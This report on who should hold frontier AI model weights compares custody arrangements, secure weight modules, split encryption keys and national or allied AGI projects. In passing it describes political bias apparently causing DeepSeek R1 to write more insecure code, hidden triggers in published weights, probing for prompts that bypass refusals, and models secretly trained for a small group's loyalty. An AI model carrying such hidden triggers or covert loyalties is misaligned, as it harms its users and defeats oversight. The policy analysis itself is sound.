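Foreign customers have the same fears about Chinese suppliers. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Some legal scholars think foreigners exaggerate the article's reach, because it limits the duty to what the law allows. Even so, a Chinese company would find it much harder to resist such a request in court than Apple did in Britain. A 2021 regulation also requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which could give officials time to exploit them before customers can fix them.

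Governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, over customers' data. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the company's chatbot in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government systems soon afterwards. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and its regulator found that the company had sent prompts to a Chinese firm without users' consent.

Those concerns largely disappear when a customer downloads the weights and runs the model itself. Microsoft forbids its employees to use DeepSeek's app but has offered a DeepSeek model on its own cloud. China could stop publishing future models, but it could not disable copies that people already have.

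Publishing a model's weights does not rule out tampering, because any hidden trigger would be included in the download. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in baseline tests. The figure rose to 27% when researchers told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that training the model to follow official political views might have caused it. The case still shows how a political bias could put security flaws into a customer's software.

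Published weights at least let outsiders run such tests as often as they like and compare results on identical copies. A customer of a closed model cannot be sure of getting the version that evaluators tested.

The United States might also restrict foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a joint statement defending open weights in July 2026, after reports that the US was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping the weights locally instead of relying on a hosting service. This takes substantial hardware; Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

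### How lost trust could harm security

If allies' hospitals and power companies stop using American models, they may defend themselves with weaker ones. British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, and it never ran code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models did so about 20 times on average. Finding exploits also helps defenders, who can then fix the flaws. However, the testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer who switched would lose less than the full difference in these results.

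Lost sales could also leave developers with less money for security. Woodward and Rogoyski say that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. A developer that loses foreign customers still has to protect the same model weights. No one knows how much it would cut from its security budget.

American officials might also learn less about attacks if foreign users switched to open models. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. It could detect this because the agent ran on its own servers. When a group runs an open model on its own machines, the developer can't see how the group uses it. But attackers' reasons for choosing a model differ from those of banks and ministries, so losing honest customers would not by itself hide many attacks.

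However, a restriction can also protect foreign customers if it keeps a dangerous model away from people who would attack them. Fable 5 is a poor example because weaker models could reproduce the reported behaviour, but a future model might be a better one. Though Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading, even a delay of a few months might give defenders time to repair their systems, provided they have access to the model in the meantime.

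Government custody of the weights probably makes most foreign customers only slightly more distrustful. If the Pentagon and Los Alamos deleted every copy they hold, American officials could still demand a German bank's data and cut off its access to the model. A foreign defence ministry has more reason to care, because an American agency with the same weights could look for ways to mislead the model that the ministry relies on.

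## Does the way custody is arranged change the answer?

OpenAI's model at Los Alamos is an extra copy, since OpenAI keeps its own. A government could instead guard the developer's site and take no copy, have the developer move its only copy to a guarded government site, or build the models itself, alone or with allies. The table compares these options, assuming that whoever runs the machines can also copy and alter the weights.

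| Arrangement | Copies of the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can refuse a use | If the custodian fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State guards the developer's site and takes no copy | The developer's own | The developer | The developer, unless a law compels it | Thieves can reach the developer's copy, and the state has no model if the developer goes bankrupt |
| State holds a second copy | The developer's, plus at least one | The developer, and whoever runs the state's copy | The developer can withhold new versions, but the state can go on using the old one | A thief can get the model from either place, but losing one copy leaves the other working |
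| Only copy moves to a state-guarded site that the developer runs | One, perhaps with a backup | The developer | The developer, by not running the model, and the state, by locking the site | Theft or destruction at one site affects everything |
| One state-led or allied project builds and holds the models | As many as the project makes | The project | The project's leaders, or member governments if the rules give them a veto | The country has no comparable developer to replace it |

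### Guarding the developer's site

If the government can provide the same protection with or without a second copy of the weights, guarding only the developer's copy is safer, by the earlier break-even condition. This arrangement also leaves the developer in control of its model.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that government teams stage attacks on frontier companies, using intelligence about real adversaries. They say no commercial testing service can fully simulate attacks by the strongest states. The tests could be almost continuous. As a model, they cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating American reactor.

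A government can also require precautions that a company could not impose alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* states that American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. At many secure government sites, staff work in windowless rooms without their phones, and sometimes without tools such as Slack or Zoom. The paper predicts that similar rules at AI companies would slow research and make it much harder to recruit and keep staff.

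When only the developer holds the weights, the government has no model to fall back on if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to serve it. A government copy would solve that problem only until the model became outdated. The developer may also lose some independence even if the government takes no copy, because officials could threaten to withdraw guards and security clearances during a dispute.

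### Moving the only copy to a guarded site

A developer could train and run its model in a building that the state guards, much as contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories. There would be no commercial copy with weaker security to steal. The developer's engineers would still do the technical work, so the government could not easily retrain the model without them, at least while they controlled the machines.

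Like other guarded sites, this one would suit an unreleased model better than a commercial service that needs copies in many data centres. The developer would also want an encrypted backup elsewhere, in case of sabotage.

Keeping the only copy of the weights on a government site would weaken the developer in a legal fight. A company that keeps its weights on its own premises can refuse to deliver them until a court has ruled. If the weights are already on a government site, officials can lock out the company's staff while the case continues, leaving the developer unable to use the model even if the government has no legal right to use it.

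### Hardware that runs the weights but never releases them

Better hardware could separate the ability to run a model from the ability to copy it. In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, a proposed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would work roughly like this:

1. The module proves cryptographically that it is genuine and correctly configured, and the developer then loads the weights.
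2. The weights go into memory that can be written only once.
3. A user's prompt goes into a separate area of memory. Fixed connections let the chip calculate with the weights but give it no way to move them into that area.
4. The module returns the answer through a narrow interface, while an independent monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations.
5. If someone tries to break into the module, it erases its secrets.

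The holder could use the model but not copy, inspect or retrain it. These limits would apply to administrators and guards as well as thieves. They would also preserve the refusals the developer trained into the model, although officials could still look for prompts that got around them.

Existing confidential computing offers weaker protection than a secure weight module would, because it relies on dozens of components and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. Gekker and colleagues think this simpler design might let engineers prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

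Nobody has built a secure weight module. Banks and other organisations already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would need the equivalent of a full GPU. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resistant to tampering by the strongest states will take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The agenda's experts ranked the module eighth in importance but did not place it in their top ten for cost-effectiveness.

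An attacker could still use the module's answers to train an imitation of the model. Designers could limit this by hiding the model's reasoning, returning less detail about alternative answers, adding random noise or watching for suspicious patterns of questions. But researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that such an interface is safe.

A government might refuse a secure weight module for several reasons. The Pentagon wants to train commercial models on classified data, and a module built only to run a model would prevent that. Officials who feared a sabotaged update could not examine the weights, and limits on the module's output would make testing harder. A false alarm could also erase the model during an emergency.

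Control of the module's keys and software updates may be the hardest issue. In today's confidential computing systems, the hardware maker manages the keys by default. If the developer controlled updates to the module, it might be able to disable a military system, a power the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting. If the government controlled them, the developer would have to trust officials not to approve an update that let the weights out.

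### Splitting the key between two parties

A simpler precaution is to encrypt the government's stored copy and give the government and the developer half of the key each, an arrangement that resembles Clipper's split escrow keys. Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 99, and in this case it is 82. The developer picks a random number, 37, as its share, and the government gets the difference, 45. Adding the two shares gives the key. (If a sum goes past 99, they keep only the last two digits.)

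A thief who steals the government's share, 45, learns nothing about the key, because the developer's share could be any number from 0 to 99, and each would produce a different key. Splitting a real 256-bit key works the same way, with numbers up to 78 digits long.

Splitting the key's digits into two halves would be less safe, because a thief who stole one half of an 80-bit key like Clipper's would have only about 1.1 trillion possibilities left, few enough for a computer to try.

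Splitting the key makes theft harder but creates another way to lose access. The table assumes that each share has a 10% chance of theft in a year and a 2% chance that its holder loses or withholds it, and that these events are independent. These numbers are illustrative.

| Who holds the key | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds all of it | 10% | 2% |
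| Two parties, both needed | 1% | About 4% |
| Three parties, any two needed | About 2.8% | About 0.1% |

Adding a third holder, such as a court, and letting any two holders recover the key would make it much less likely that a bankruptcy or dispute locked everyone out. This can work because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Someone draws a line whose height at zero is the key and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on it. Any two holders can then draw the line and find the key. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with five holders, any three of whom can recover the key.

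This also protects against ordinary human failings. A sole keyholder can be corrupt, ill or on holiday, as NIST's Apostol Vassilev points out in comments quoted by Security Magazine.

Splitting the decryption key between the government and the developer protects the government's copy of the weights only while it is stored and encrypted. It doesn't protect the copy that the developer runs. Once both parties decrypt the government's copy for use, an administrator could copy or retrain the weights. Holding part of the key also gives the developer no say over what analysts ask the model. The developer could refuse to help decrypt the file again after a shutdown, but that would achieve nothing if someone had saved the key or the decrypted weights.

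Threshold cryptography partly solves this problem for keys by letting several parties decrypt a file together without ever assembling the key in one place. Brandão and colleagues warn that the extra connections between the parties can give attackers more ways in. And decrypting a model file still produces a complete set of weights. In principle the parties could run the model on separate shares of the weights, but known methods would make a frontier model impractically slow.

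Split control would last longer if decryption happened only inside a secure weight module. The module could require approval from both the developer and the government before it loaded a model or accepted a software update. Neither could then extract the weights without the other. But the developer could also veto updates, which a military might accept in peacetime but resent during a war.

### One project for a country or an alliance

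Some proposals would put frontier development in one project instead of adding government protection to several companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It ranks a single national project first for security, the partnership second and private companies last. It ranks the partnership first for resistance to misuse, private companies second and the national project last. It considers the partnership the least feasible of the three. These rankings are based on the paper's judgement rather than on measurements.

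In this plan, the machines that train the model would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. The project might later send the trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. The paper compares this to an enrichment plant that sends fuel to nuclear power stations.

Those deliveries would bring back the problem of extra copies. If one central site and eight licensed sites each had a 3% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one site that year would be about 24%. The paper's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and China reportedly stole many of the designs. The paper also discusses letting member countries use the model through an interface, which would be safer.

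*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is more specific about who would control the weights. It bases its plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

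The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of what is needed to decrypt them, if this proves technically feasible. Decryption would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If the founders had equal shares, any four could block decryption, and the United States could not decrypt the weights alone. But six other founders could decrypt them without the United States, which would probably lead it to reject the arrangement.

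The scheme is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. But by then the model would probably be running, and half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. Splitting the encryption would not stop officials there from copying the decrypted weights.

Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project would give the leaders of every founding country kill switches for the data centres. The switches could stop the machines but could not erase a copy of the weights already taken elsewhere. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests that each founding country could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Its author has also become more hesitant about whether an international project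 is desirable at all.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a project under direct US government control safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Her recommendations, which draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, include:

- a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models
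- emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start
- checkpoints where development stops until the project has made a positive case that it is safe to continue
- a channel for resolving staff members' safety concerns, with a representative to protect the person's identity
- separate teams for managing risks and for measuring them
- plans for what to do if someone steals the weights or tries to seize power within the project.

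She also wants urgent warnings to reach leaders quickly. The US government already has a system called CRITIC for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The board would partly replace a private developer's power to refuse the government. But its independence would depend on politics, because Congress could change its powers and a president might try to ignore it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly argues that competing companies have to offer good products to survive, while a project without competitors would share access or accept limits only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse.

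It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several companies. A single project would have more money for protection and fewer systems to defend. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the resources for a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive to try.

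Supporters of a single project can reply that thieves would attack the least secure of several companies. That is a good reason for the government to enforce the same high standard at every company, but doing so does not require a merger. If protecting every company against the strongest states is too expensive, the government could limit the most dangerous work to the few sites it can protect.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Officials who controlled the only leading models could use them against political opponents or to stay in office. Few outsiders would have the expertise to detect a model secretly trained to be loyal to a small group.

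The risk would be greatest if AI began to improve itself very quickly. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could then decide what happened next for the whole world, and could choose whether to share that power.

A single project would also make ordinary mistakes harder to recover from. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI and other suppliers. A country with only one project would have no other supplier if that project's model turned out to be unsafe, and every team in the project might have used the same flawed training method.
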